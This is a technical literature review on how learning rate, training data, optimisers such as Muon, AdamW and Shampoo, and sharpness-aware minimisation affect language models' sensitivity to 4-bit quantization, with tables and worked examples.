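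The evidence that flatness explains sensitivity is correlational. The learning rate affects the size of the weights, the curvature and the sensitivity to rounding, and none of the experiments changed curvature alone. In plots of the loss around the trained weights, the rounded copy lay further from the original in runs with higher learning rates, yet its loss was lower. A wider, flatter region would explain this. Larger weights in normalised layers could explain the greater distance and the lower curvature, but not the smaller damage from rounding, because rescaling the weights does not change that damage. Experiments that train for flatness directly could test whether it explains sensitivity more generally.

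### Data still matters in small models

*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a reply from researchers who attribute the rising sensitivity to the amount of data. Its co-author Aditi Raghunathan also co-wrote *Scaling Laws for Precision*. Watts, Li and colleagues trained 60-million-parameter models on 12 to 192 billion tokens, or 200 to 3,200 tokens per parameter, with a cosine schedule. As Kumar and colleagues had found, 4-bit rounding did much more damage after the longest runs.

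A warmup-stable-decay schedule did not remove the problem. When Watts and colleagues kept the learning rate constant until the last 10% of training, the models trained with AdamW were still most sensitive at the largest amounts of data. This fits the slower growth that Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues saw at 70 million parameters. (Sharpness-aware minimisation also helped most after long training.)

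Yet Watts and colleagues confirmed that the learning rate matters. In the 192-billion-token runs, the damage from 4-bit rounding kept falling as the peak rate was raised to 0.003, ten times the rate that gave the lowest loss before rounding. Shortening the decay from the last 20% of training to the last 10% also gave a better model after 4-bit rounding, although the 20% decay gave the best model before rounding.

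Differences in peak learning rate may partly explain why sensitivity stayed flat at 160 million parameters but grew in other experiments. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues used a peak of 0.003 for the run that they decayed at different points. Kumar and colleagues used 0.0006 for their smallest model, and Watts and colleagues found that 0.0003 worked best before rounding. Higher rates reduce sensitivity, so they may also delay the point at which more data begins to do harm. The models also differ in size, data and batch size, so only a sweep over both the peak rate and the amount of data could confirm this.

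Both causes could act together through a known pattern in gradient descent. During training, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which measures the loss's sharpest curvature, tends to rise to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stay there. Halving the learning rate doubles this limit. Kumar and colleagues speculate that language models may take a very long time to reach the limit, which would explain why sensitivity keeps growing with data. Learning-rate decay would raise the limit and let curvature increase again. This account is only a possibility, because the simple form of the rule applies to plain gradient descent and these models are trained with variants of Adam.

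The evidence on the effect of data is incomplete for large models. SmolLM3's long phase at a constant learning rate makes it unlikely that sensitivity keeps growing at the rate in the fitted laws, but the controlled comparison of decays at different points used a model with only 160 million parameters. A stronger test would train one model with several billion parameters, apply the same learning-rate decay after 1 trillion and after 10 trillion tokens, and quantize both resulting copies.

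## Language models trained with different optimisers

Most of the learning-rate experiments used AdamW or a close variant. AdamW has long been the default optimiser for language models, but that is changing. *MeqMuon* (Shi, Wang and Li, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 among the large models trained with Muon, which often reaches a lower loss than AdamW on the same data. However, Muon lost this advantage completely in the main study of how the optimiser affects sensitivity to rounding.

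### How AdamW, Muon and Shampoo change a weight matrix

AdamW divides each weight's step by √v, the square root of that weight's average squared gradient. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) introduced AdamW's method of applying weight decay as a separate factor. Earlier software added the decay to the gradient, so dividing by √v made the decay stronger for some weights than for others.

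Muon, which evens out the singular values of each matrix's update, first adds up recent gradients in a momentum matrix B. Instead of computing B's singular values, it divides B by its overall length to get X and then repeats this step five times:

X ← 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X.

Each iteration changes a singular value σ to 3.4445σ − 4.7750σ³ + 2.0315σ⁵. Over five iterations, a value of 0.1 becomes 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and then 0.71, which is close enough to 1 for training. Muon applies only to the matrices inside the network. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) still uses AdamW to train the embeddings, the output layer and the normalisation gains.

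Shampoo, introduced by Gupta, Koren and Singer (2018), in *Shampoo*, keeps a record of past gradients G for the rows of a matrix and another for its columns (η is the learning rate):

L ← L + GGᵀ, R ← R + GᵀG, W ← W − η · L^(−1/4) · G · R^(−1/4).

Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, compared these rules with all averaging switched off. Adam then uses only the sign of each gradient, while Shampoo sets every singular value to exactly 1, as Muon aims to do. Take a gradient matrix with rows (5, 3) and (3, 5), which has singular values of 8 and 2:

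| Rule, without averaging | Update matrix (rows) | Singular values |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | (5, 3), (3, 5) | 8 and 2 |
| Adam | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2 and 0 |
| Muon and Shampoo | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 and 1 |

In this example, Adam's update acts in only one direction, although the gradient had two. Muon and Shampoo differ only in how they use past gradients. Suppose the gradient goes from 8 to 2 in one direction and from 2 to 8 in another. Shampoo adds the squared gradients, which gives 8² + 2² = 68 in both directions, and divides the current gradient by the square root of that sum, so its steps are 2/√68 = 0.24 and 8/√68 = 0.97. Muon adds the gradients themselves, gets 10 in both directions, and takes two equal steps.

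### Equal loss before rounding, unequal loss after

In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained OLMo2-style models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. They used six optimisers: AdamW, Muon, Shampoo, SOAP, Scion (which orthogonalises its updates as Muon does) and PSGD (which, like Shampoo, multiplies the gradient by a learned matrix on each side). They tried eight learning rates for every optimiser at each size up to 760 million parameters, but tuned the other settings only on the smallest model. At 1.5 billion parameters, they used only AdamW, Muon and Shampoo.

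Before rounding, models trained with Muon had the highest accuracy at every size from 350 million parameters upwards. At 1.5 billion parameters, they averaged 69.2% on three benchmarks, compared with 68.2% for Shampoo and 67.9% for AdamW.

To compare sensitivity fairly, Vlassis and colleagues then took models with the same validation loss, the lowest that every optimiser could reach at that model size. They quantized the weights and inputs of all linear layers to 4 bits (W4A4) with round-to-nearest, using one scale per row, set by the row's largest value. The table shows the loss on test data after quantization.

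| Optimiser | 50M | 125M | 350M | 500M | 760M | 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared loss before rounding | 3.73 | 3.32 | 2.97 | 2.80 | 2.75 | 2.57 |
| AdamW | 5.45 | 4.23 | 4.27 | 3.73 | 3.48 | 3.77 |
| Muon | 4.31 | 4.15 | 4.94 | 4.82 | 4.93 | 9.73 |
| Shampoo | 4.73 | 4.79 | 3.25 | 5.22 | 3.22 | 3.64 |
| SOAP | 4.03 | 3.79 | 4.22 | 3.99 | 6.32 | – |
| Scion | 4.12 | 3.80 | 3.95 | 4.47 | 3.76 | – |
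| PSGD | 4.10 | 3.70 | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.78 | – |

At 1.5 billion parameters, all three models initially give the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 13, on a geometric average. Rounding the weights lowers this to 1 in 38 with Shampoo, 1 in 43 with AdamW and 1 in 17,000 with Muon. Benchmark accuracy falls less sharply, to 63.9% with Shampoo, 62.5% with AdamW and 47.8% with Muon, compared with about 33% for guessing.

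Vlassis and colleagues report no repeated runs, so small differences are weak evidence. But Muon's disadvantage against AdamW is large and appears at all four sizes from 350 million parameters upwards, so a single bad run is unlikely to explain it. Muon tends to reach a given loss sooner, so its models had probably trained on fewer tokens, which should have made them less sensitive to quantization.

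The case for Shampoo over AdamW is weaker. Shampoo has the highest accuracy at the four largest sizes, but at 760 million parameters its lead is 0.04 points. At 500 million, it has the highest accuracy but also the highest loss of the six optimisers. At 50 and 125 million, Shampoo and AdamW both have higher loss than Muon, SOAP, Scion and PSGD.

The ranking of optimisers therefore depends on model size, so results from small models may not hold for larger ones. He and colleagues had found that SOAP made a 125-million-parameter model less sensitive to W8A8 quantization. In this comparison, SOAP also beats AdamW at 125 million parameters, but it does worst at 760 million.

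Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* that Muon's lead similarly disappears after fine-tuning. They measured how well a model learned a new task and how much of its earlier ability it lost. Muon's models did better after short pretraining and AdamW's after long pretraining, although Muon had the lower pretraining loss throughout. On one set of mathematics questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per parameter in 30-million-parameter models, but at only 10 in 600-million-parameter models. At the 20 tokens per parameter that Vlassis and colleagues used, the order would therefore also reverse somewhere between these two sizes. Fine-tuning changes the weights very differently from rounding, so the two reversals may have separate causes.

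### Outlier measures give the wrong order

Outliers do not appear to explain these differences. Vlassis and colleagues measured outliers with the max-to-median ratio, the largest magnitude in a token's activation vector divided by the median magnitude. Muon's models had the lowest ratios and Shampoo's the highest, yet Muon did not rank first after rounding. Across the six optimisers at 760 million parameters, neither this ratio nor kurtosis correlated much with accuracy after rounding.

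The ratio rose with the learning rate under every optimiser, in line with what He and colleagues found for kurtosis. But it describes only how coarse the grid is at one point in the network and does not capture how later layers affect the error.

### Following the error through the network

Vlassis and colleagues therefore proposed a measure of the accumulated error. They treat the network as a chain of modules, such as linear layers, normalisation layers and activation functions. If hₗ stands for the original activations after module l, and Δhₗ for the change that rounding causes in them, the measure is

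Rₗ = ‖Δhₗ‖² / ‖hₗ‖².

The change has two sources. The module receives a disturbed input, and rounding has altered the module itself. The size of each contribution depends on which change one makes first, so the method averages over both orders. This splits Δhₗ exactly into a part aₗ from the disturbed input and a part bₗ from the altered module. Expanding the square of their sum gives

Rₗ = Aₗ + Bₗ + Cₗ, with Aₗ = ‖aₗ‖² / ‖hₗ‖², Bₗ = ‖bₗ‖² / ‖hₗ‖² and Cₗ = 2 aₗ·bₗ / ‖hₗ‖².

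Suppose a module multiplies its input by 2. Rounding changes this factor to 2.2, and a disturbance changes the input from 1 to 1.2, so the output changes from 2 to 2.64. The disturbed input adds 0.40 to the output if the module is unrounded and 0.44 if it is rounded, so a is the average, 0.42. Rounding the module adds 0.20 with the original input and 0.24 with the disturbed input, so b is 0.22. Then R = 0.64² / 2² = 0.102, the sum of A = 0.044, B = 0.012 and C = 0.046.

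In the 760-million-parameter models, A made up nearly all of R at almost every module, meaning that most of the error came from earlier modules. Outlier measures describe the newly added error, which was a small part of the total.

What matters most is then how much each module amplifies the error it inherits. The gain measures this:

Gₗ = Aₗ / Rₗ₋₁.

In the example, the inherited error is 0.2² = 0.04, so the gain is 0.044 / 0.04 = 1.10. Small differences in gain can compound across modules. Fifty modules with a gain of 1.1 would multiply the squared relative error by 117, and fifty with a gain of 1.2 would multiply it by 9,100.

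For a linear layer with weights W and weight errors E, the gain is a product of two ratios:

Gₗ = (‖W + ½E‖ / ‖W‖)² · (cos φ / cos ψ)².

Here ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. The inherited error is stretched by a fraction cos φ of this maximum, and the original activations by a fraction cos ψ. If a layer stretches one direction by 4 and another by 1, the gain is (1/4)² = 1/16 when the activations lie along the first direction and the error along the second. If both lie along the same direction, the gain is 1.

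The first ratio was close to 1 for every optimiser, so rounding hardly changed the maximum stretch. The differences in gain came from the second ratio. Linear layers had the highest gain with Muon and the lowest with AdamW and Shampoo. The inherited error pointed away from the directions that the weights stretch most, especially with AdamW.

Muon's even updates may be part of the reason. A matrix that stretches all directions equally keeps the error the same size relative to the activations, while one with a few dominant directions can amplify the activations more than the error. Dominant directions also create outliers. In two of the three SigLIP2 layers that *S2D* examined, about 90% of the largest activations' magnitude came from the largest singular value. Uneven matrices could therefore produce more outliers and still pass on less error. No experiment has tested this explanation, and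 it does not explain why Shampoo, whose updates are very similar to Muon's, has a low gain.

Chen and colleagues found that errors from successive blocks partly cancel in pretrained models. Almost all of that cancellation came from the way blocks respond to a disturbed input, which is counted here as part of A, so the finding is consistent with a small interaction term C.

In the 760-million-parameter models, R at the end of the network, which measures how far the final activations have moved, correlated strongly with accuracy after rounding. This is limited support because only six optimisers were compared, and larger changes in the final activations should reduce accuracy anyway. R can be calculated only after the network has been rounded, so it can help locate a problem but not predict one.

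### Training at 4 bits from the start

Muon's collapse does not occur when the network trains with rounding in place. Vlassis and colleagues trained each model again from scratch with QuEST, a QAT method that also applies a Hadamard transform and clips extreme values. These are the results at 1.5 billion parameters:

| Optimiser | Loss, full precision | Loss, W4A4 QAT | Accuracy, full precision | Accuracy, W4A4 QAT |
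|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.627 | 2.655 | 67.9% | 66.8% |
| Muon | 2.612 | 2.651 | 69.2% | 67.1% |
| Shampoo | 2.622 | 2.640 | 68.2% | 67.3% |

Muon still loses the most from quantization, but it remains slightly ahead of AdamW. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of training with rounding from that of the better quantizer, which might have been enough on its own to keep Muon ahead.

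Shampoo lost the least accuracy at the three largest model sizes, and AdamW or SOAP did at the three smallest. Vlassis and colleagues also estimated that a 4-bit model trained with Shampoo matches a full-precision model with 87.9% as many parameters, compared with 86.3% for AdamW and 85.2% for Muon. The uncertainty on Shampoo's figure is 1.8 points, which is larger than its lead over AdamW. At 1.5 billion parameters, each training step with Shampoo took 27% longer than with AdamW and needed 91 gigabytes of memory instead of 66.

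### A contrary result and its correction

In January 2026, Sander, Jalaian and Dasari (2026), in *Advancing Model Refinement*, reported the opposite: models fine-tuned with Muon lost less accuracy at 4 bits than models fine-tuned with Adam, on six of eight benchmarks. Their experiment differed from that of Vlassis and colleagues in almost every respect:

| | Vlassis and colleagues | Sander and colleagues |
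|---|---|---|
| Model | OLMo2 style, 50M to 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct |
| Training stage | Pretraining from scratch | Fine-tuning with LoRA |
| Weights | 4 bits, round-to-nearest | 4 bits, GPTQ |
| Activations | 4 bits | 16 bits |

A correction by Sander and colleagues has since resolved the conflict. They explain that their training software had replaced the chosen optimiser with its default, AdamW, so the "Muon" and "Adam" models were trained with the same optimiser. They now say that the finding about Muon "should not be relied on".

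The mistake makes the comparison useful as a measurement of noise. Neither group used Muon, though their settings came from separate searches, and their accuracy drops on one benchmark still differed by 1.7 points. The study's table shows the supposed Muon models ahead on only five of eight benchmarks. If each benchmark were a coin toss, that group would win at least five 36% of the time. Sander and colleagues add that repeated GPTQ roundings of one model can differ by several points.

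The two groups had nearly identical weight distributions, with a kurtosis of about 4.60 in both on every benchmark. This would probably have been true even if the comparison had worked, because LoRA freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each matrix. The pretrained weights therefore dominate the result, whichever optimiser trains the correction. *S2D* found something similar for activations when switching to Muon for a model already pretrained with AdamW did little to remove its outliers.

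A repeat with the right optimiser could find no difference without contradicting Muon's collapse after pretraining, because leaving activations unrounded and using GPTQ would both make a difference harder to see. *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) rounded only the weights of two small models after further pretraining, and Muon and AdamW nearly tied. Vlassis and colleagues did not round weights and activations separately, so it is unknown which causes Muon's collapse.

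Outlier-Safe Pre-Training remains the best evidence in Muon's favour, but *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) notes that the optimiser's effect still has to be separated from the architecture's.

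## Sharpness-aware training and whether flatness explains the differences

Replacing AdamW with Muon changes a model in so many ways that it is hard to tell which ones affect its sensitivity to rounding. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a narrower change. It keeps the existing optimiser and alters only the point at which the gradient is computed, aiming to reach a flatter region of the loss. If flatness makes networks less sensitive to rounding, SAM should reduce the damage rounding causes.

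### The worst nearby point

Ordinary training lowers the loss L(w) at the current weights w. SAM lowers the highest loss within a distance ρ of them:

minimise over w: max L(w + ε), where ‖ε‖₂ ≤ ρ.

Suppose the loss of a network with a single weight has two minima. The first has a loss of 0.10 and a curvature of 1,000, and the second has a loss of 0.11 and a curvature of 10. The first is better under the ordinary training objective. With ρ = 0.05, the worst nearby loss is 0.10 + ½ · 1,000 · 0.05² = 1.35 for the first minimum and 0.11 + ½ · 10 · 0.05² = 0.12 for the second, so the second is better under SAM's objective.

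Finding the exact worst point would take too long, so each training step approximates it with two moves:

ε = ρ · g / ‖g‖₂, then w ← w − η · ∇L(w + ε).

Each step of sharpness-aware training first computes the gradient at the current weights and moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss. It then computes a new gradient there and uses it to update the original weights. If the underlying optimiser is AdamW, the new gradient goes through AdamW's usual averaging and scaling. Computing two gradients per step roughly doubles the compute needed for training.

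To first order, the worst nearby loss is L(w) + ρ‖g‖₂, where g is the gradient, so SAM resembles the ℓ2 gradient penalty that Alizadeh and colleagues tested. That penalty vanishes at an exact minimum, but the worst nearby loss is still ½ρ²λ above the minimum, where λ is the Hessian's largest eigenvalue. In practice, SAM uses gradients from small batches, and theoretical work that Watts and colleagues cite suggests that it then lowers the Hessian's trace more than λ.

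Curvature in the worst direction can be much larger than average curvature. If a network has 100 weights, and the loss has a curvature of 100 along one direction and 1 along the other 99, a weight error of length 1 raises the loss by 50 in the worst direction, but by only ½ · 199 / 100 ≈ 1.0 on average over random directions. Rounding errors are not chosen to point in the worst direction, so average curvature should matter more.

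SAM also moves the weights much less than rounding does. A common choice of ρ, the length of SAM's perturbation across all the weights together, is 0.05. If a network has 60 million weights with a typical size of 0.02, its weight vector has a length of about 155. The 9.5% error that Chen and colleagues measured for 4-bit rounding would be about 15 long, or 300 times ρ. SAM can help with rounding only if flatness close to the weights extends much further out.

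### BERT fine-tuned with SAM

Na, Mehta and Strubell (2022) ran an early test in *Train Flat, Then Compress*. They expected weights in a neighbourhood of uniformly low loss to withstand any kind of compression, so they tested pruning (removing weights) as well as rounding. They fine-tuned BERT with Adam or with SAM on top of Adam, on eight language tasks from the GLUE benchmark and on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. They then used PyTorch's standard tool to round the weights and activations to 8 bits. The table shows mean scores over three runs, with the standard deviation after rounding.

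| Task | Adam, before | Adam, 8-bit | SAM, before | SAM, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.4 | 78.2 ± 4.0 | 84.7 | 83.5 ± 0.1 |
| QQP | 88.0 | 85.4 ± 1.9 | 88.2 | 86.9 ± 0.3 |
| STS-B | 89.1 | 86.5 ± 1.1 | 89.4 | 87.2 ± 0.8 |
| QNLI | 91.5 | 89.1 ± 0.4 | 91.3 | 89.8 ± 0.5 |
| MRPC | 89.6 | 86.8 ± 1.7 | 91.2 | 89.4 ± 0.8 |
| RTE | 67.6 | 56.8 ± 4.5 | 67.9 | 65.7 ± 1.7 |
| SST-2 | 92.7 | 91.2 ± 0.9 | 93.1 | 92.4 ± 0.4 |
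| CoLA | 60.5 | 56.0 ± 2.9 | 59.1 | 54.9 ± 0.8 |
| SQuAD | 89.2 | 80.1 ± 1.9 | 89.2 | 84.9 ± 0.6 |

Rounding lowers the score by an average of 4.7 points after Adam and 2.2 after SAM. (Elsewhere, the study gives Adam's SQuAD score before rounding as 88.5, which hardly changes the average.) The gaps on some tasks are uncertain because Adam's rounded models vary so much from run to run that one bad run could account for much of the loss on MNLI or RTE. But the loss is smaller after SAM on all nine tasks, which would happen once in 512 times if the two methods were equal.

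The evidence that SAM helps is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence that flatness is the reason is weaker. Na and colleagues measured sharpness as the largest rise in loss within a small box around the weights, searching a random subset of directions. SAM reduced sharpness, but not in proportion to the benefit. On STS-B, sharpness fell from 160.9 to 45.8, yet the drop in score from rounding shrank only from 2.5 to 2.2 points. On RTE, sharpness fell from 49.0 to 28.4, and the drop in score shrank from 10.8 to 2.2 points.

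Na and colleagues did not round weights and activations separately, so SAM may have helped partly by making activations easier to round. They avoid strong claims about flat minima in general because they tried few methods besides SAM for reaching them. Weight averaging, another way to find flatter regions, also helped with pruning, but they did not test it with rounding.

### Pretraining with SAM

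In May 2026, Watts and colleagues trained one set of their 60-million-parameter models with SAM on top of AdamW from the start of pretraining, and another with AdamW alone. Both sets used the learning rates that worked best for AdamW, which put SAM at a slight disadvantage.

At 24 billion tokens, 4-bit rounding raised the loss by 0.14 with AdamW and by 0.08 with SAM. In the longest runs, where the models trained with AdamW had become much more sensitive to rounding, the rise was two to three times smaller with SAM. Models with 20 and 150 million parameters followed a similar pattern.

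The SAM models had a similar or slightly higher loss before rounding, and models with a higher loss often degrade less. Watts and colleagues compared models at equal starting loss in fine-tuning, and SAM's still forgot less than AdamW's. They did not report the same comparison for rounding, but a slightly higher starting loss is unlikely to explain a twofold or threefold difference.

Since sensitivity rises as the learning rate decays, Watts and colleagues also tried SAM only during the decay, the last 10% of training. This increased training compute by about 10%, compared with 100% for using SAM throughout, and still reduced the damage from 4-bit rounding, especially in the longest runs.

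They then applied this late version to OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. They trained one copy on a final 50 billion tokens with AdamW and another with SAM. Before rounding, the AdamW copy averaged 43.2% on ten benchmarks and the SAM copy averaged 42.9%. After rounding to NF4, a 4-bit format with unevenly spaced levels, the AdamW copy averaged 38.9% and the SAM copy 40.6%. Measured from the AdamW copy's original 43.2%, the drop was 4.3 points with AdamW and 2.6 points with SAM, about 40% smaller.

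About three quarters of that benefit comes from one benchmark, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K:

| Benchmarks | AdamW, before | AdamW, 4-bit | SAM, before | SAM, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 44.0% | 21.6% | 42.5% | 35.2% |
| Average of the other nine | 43.1% | 40.8% | 43.0% | 41.2% |

On the other nine benchmarks, the average drop is 2.3 points with AdamW and 1.8 with SAM, and on three of them the SAM model loses slightly more. GSM8K requires several reasoning steps, and a mistake in any of them can make the answer wrong, so a small difference in robustness may have a large effect there. But each method was run only once, and a single benchmark is weak evidence for the 40% figure.

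### SAM on top of Muon

The October 2026 study *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* found much smaller gains. It combined SAM with SGD, AdamW and Muon, and introduced SOMA, a family of methods for Muon that even out the singular values of the disturbance ε, as Muon does for its updates.

FP-SOMA computes a new gradient for the disturbance and subtracts most of the running average of past gradients, which leaves mainly the noise from the current batch. Plain SOMA builds the disturbance from the previous step's gradient and Muon's momentum, so it needs only one new gradient per step. On a 124-million-parameter model, it added 3% to Muon's training time per epoch, whereas the methods that compute two gradients per step took 2.4 to 2.9 times as long as Muon.

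The study continued the training of published models for a few hundred million tokens and then rounded the weights to 4 bits with AWQ, leaving activations in high precision. These are the perplexities for Pythia-70M, averaged over three runs:

| Training | Before | 4-bit | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 37.77 | 43.24 | 14.46% ± 0.14 |
| SGD with SAM | 37.82 | 43.33 | 14.56% ± 0.08 |
| AdamW | 34.03 | 37.81 | 11.12% ± 0.04 |
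| AdamW with SAM | 33.80 | 37.34 | 10.46% ± 0.06 |
| Muon | 33.60 | 37.28 | 10.96% ± 0.27 |
| Muon with SOMA | 33.66 | 37.21 | 10.55% ± 0.19 |
| Muon with FP-SOMA | 33.65 | 37.08 | 10.20% ± 0.26 |

Muon's rise is 10.96% without FP-SOMA and 10.20% with it. SAM has a similar effect with AdamW, where the runs vary less and the difference is clearer, but it has no effect with SGD. The choice of base optimiser matters far more than adding SAM.

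The rise in perplexity from rounding can be misleading on its own. In the 124-million-parameter model, the rise was smaller with FP-SOMA than with Muon (3.42% against 3.98%), but only because FP-SOMA had made the model slightly worse before rounding (23.07 against 22.96). After rounding, perplexity was 23.86 with FP-SOMA and 23.87 with Muon.

These small gains are consistent with the larger ones from pretraining. The models had fewer tokens in which to become flatter, less than 1% of the number in OLMo-2-1B's final phase. AWQ also protects the most important weights, which leaves less damage for SAM to prevent.

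### Sharpness relative to the size of the weights

SAM lowered the largest eigenvalue in Kim and Kratsios's image classifiers but did not measurably change their small 4-bit loss. It clearly helped Yang and colleagues' MobileNetV2, which was more fragile. SAM may therefore help mainly when rounding does substantial damage. But that cannot explain why the ResNet-18 trained without weight decay was both the flattest and the most sensitive. If flatness does protect networks, the largest eigenvalue must be a poor measure of it.

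Part of the problem is that an eigenvalue describes how the loss responds to an error of fixed length, whereas rounding errors grow with the weights. AskariHemmat, Jeddi and colleagues (2024), in *QGen*, show how much difference this makes. They compared ordinary image classifiers with others trained by QAT, and measured flatness by adding random noise to the weights. One version of the measure ignores the size of the weights and the other takes it into account. These are the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where lower values mean a flatter region:

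| Training | Length of weight vector | Sharpness, ignoring weight size | Sharpness, relative to weight size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 379 | 7.9 | 22.2 |
| 8-bit QAT | 213 | 20.4 | 17.6 |
| 4-bit QAT | 213 | 35.0 | 17.8 |
| 2-bit QAT | 214 | 245.7 | 18.0 |

The full-precision network is the flattest of the four by the first measure but the sharpest by the second. AskariHemmat and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers combined SAM with QAT because they ignored weight size and so believed that quantization makes minima sharper. However, one 4-bit ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 looked sharper than its full-precision counterpart by both measures.

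The study did not round the full-precision networks after training, so its results don't test whether flat networks tolerate rounding. But they do mean that a claim about flatness needs to specify a scale.

The second-order estimate can supply one. If an error has a random direction and a length of r times the length of the weight vector, then

average rise in loss ≈ ½ · r² · ‖w‖² · trace(H) / n,

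where n is the number of weights. Suppose one network has a weight vector of length 100 and a trace of 1,000, and another of the same size has a length of 400 and a trace of 100. The products ‖w‖² · trace(H) are 10 million and 16 million. The second network has a tenth of the raw curvature, but the same relative error does more damage to it. The formula works best one layer at a time, because layers can differ greatly in scale.

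SAM's radius ρ is an absolute distance. If training enlarges the weights, a perturbation of length 0.05 becomes smaller relative to them, so a network can partly satisfy SAM's objective without becoming more robust to rounding. A variant called ASAM prevents this by scaling the perturbation to the size of the weights, but none of these studies reports how ASAM affects robustness to rounding.

### Small errors and full-sized errors

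Curvature describes the loss very close to the trained weights, and 4-bit quantization errors may be too large for it to predict the change in loss. For example, f(x) = x² and h(x) = x² + 100x⁴ have the same value, slope and curvature at zero. They differ by only 1% at x = 0.01, but at x = 0.5 they are 0.25 and 6.5. Kim and Kratsios prove more generally that if a rule for deciding which blocks of a model need more bits uses only the loss, slope and curvature at the original weights, its choice can be worse than the best one by any amount.

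They also tested how much this matters in ten language models with 160 million to 8 billion parameters. They ranked each model's blocks by rounding the weights of one block at a time to 4 bits and measuring the rise in loss. They then recorded the error e that each rounded block added to the hidden state, and injected a fraction r of it into the original model, with r between 1/16 and 1. The table shows the average rank correlation between this ranking and each of four measures.

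| Measure | Seven Pythia and Qwen2.5 models | Three held-out models |
|---|---|---|
| Loss rise from the full error (r = 1) | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Loss rise from 1/16 of the error | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Hessian trace | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Hessian trace times squared weight error | 0.70 | 0.22 |

In the three held-out models (Phi-3.5-mini, Granite-3.1-8B and Hermes-3), the trace is almost no help in predicting which blocks are most sensitive to quantization. Including the size of the weight errors barely improves the prediction, so the missing information must lie in the direction of those errors or in how the loss behaves further from the trained weights.

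The contrast between 0.15 and 0.87 is still weaker evidence against curvature than it appears. Injecting the full error has exactly the same effect as rounding the block, so the 0.87 correlation mainly shows that blocks that do damage on one set of texts also do damage on another. As Kim and Kratsios acknowledge, the comparison also changes two things at once, because the Hessian measures describe changes to the weights while the injected errors change the hidden state.

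The poor result for small errors may not be due to curvature either. When the error is scaled to a small fraction r of its full size, the loss rises by roughly ar + br², where a is the slope along the error and b depends on the curvature. The slope therefore matters relatively more as the error shrinks. If one block has a = 0.002 and b = 0.050, and another has a = 0.006 and b = 0.030, the first does more damage at r = 1 (0.052 against 0.036) but less at r = 1/16 (0.0003 against 0.0005). In this example, the curvature term alone would have correctly ranked the blocks by their damage at r = 1. In nine of the ten models, doubling the error from half to full size multiplied the damage in a typical block by about four, as a purely quadratic loss would.

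Measuring the damage directly is a better way to decide which blocks to keep at higher precision than using the curvature score. Kim and Kratsios compared the two on seven models of up to 32 billion parameters, rounding the chosen blocks to 8 bits and the other blocks to 4 bits with GPTQ. The direct measurement gave lower perplexity in all 14 comparisons, though usually by a small margin. With half the blocks at 8 bits, OLMo-2-7B had a perplexity of 10.49 using the direct measurement and 11.02 using the curvature score.

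### Blocks within one model and models from different recipes

A measure that fails to rank the blocks within a model by their sensitivity to rounding may still rank training recipes correctly. Suppose a model has three blocks with traces of 1, 2 and 3, and rounding them raises the loss by 5, 3 and 1 respectively. The trace ranks these blocks backwards. If a different recipe halves every trace and every rise in loss, the trace still ranks the blocks backwards within each model, but the model with the lower total trace also has the smaller rise in loss. Differences between blocks that are unrelated to training, such as their position in the network, can hide an effect that the recipe has on all of them.

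Measuring how far rounding moves a model's output has produced such a mismatch. Among the optimisers that Vlassis and colleagues compared, the models whose final activations moved furthest also lost the most accuracy. But within Pythia-6.9B, Kim and Kratsios found that the blocks whose rounding moved the output probabilities furthest tended to raise the loss least, with a rank correlation of −0.45. They predicted that the mismatch would recur in Pythia-12B, and it did, with a correlation of −0.22. Rounding a block can move probability between wrong tokens without making the right one less likely.

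The block results are therefore a reason for caution when using curvature to predict the effect of a particular rounding error, but they provide little evidence about whether SAM or a higher learning rate works by making a model flatter. The evidence on that question from comparisons between training recipes is mixed. The trace closely tracked the rounding error in the learning-rate experiments of Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues, but the largest eigenvalue was useless for ranking image classifiers.

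### Random noise of a fixed relative size

The most informative test of flatness across recipes does not use the Hessian. Watts and colleagues added random noise to every layer of their models and set its norm to a fixed share of the norm of that layer's weights, between 0.9% and 2.5%. The loss rose less in the SAM models than in the AdamW models, and the gap was widest after the longest training, as with 4-bit rounding. Higher peak learning rates and shorter decays reduced the damage from both noise and rounding.

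The noise in this test had the same relative size in every model, whatever its outliers, so the SAM models must be less sensitive to a given relative error. This rules out the alternative explanation that SAM helped with rounding by producing fewer outliers and therefore a smaller quantization step.

The best-supported form of the flatness hypothesis is that a model tolerates rounding if its loss rises little, on average over random directions, when the weights change by a realistic fraction of their own size. The worst-case form, based on the largest eigenvalue, has much less support, because that eigenvalue ignores the scale of the weights and describes a direction that rounding errors rarely follow. SAM uses a nearly worst-case disturbance during training, but this doesn't contradict the average-case form, since small-batch SAM probably lowers average curvature as well.

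It is less certain how well curvature at the trained weights predicts the response to larger errors. The strongest noise was about a quarter of the relative size of a typical 4-bit error, so by the second-order estimate it should do about 14 times less damage. Watts and colleagues checked that estimate only for the weight changes that fine-tuning makes, and they did not measure curvature along the rounding errors. SAM lowered the curvature along the fine-tuning changes, and the estimate usually overstated the rise in loss, by more in models that had trained for longer.

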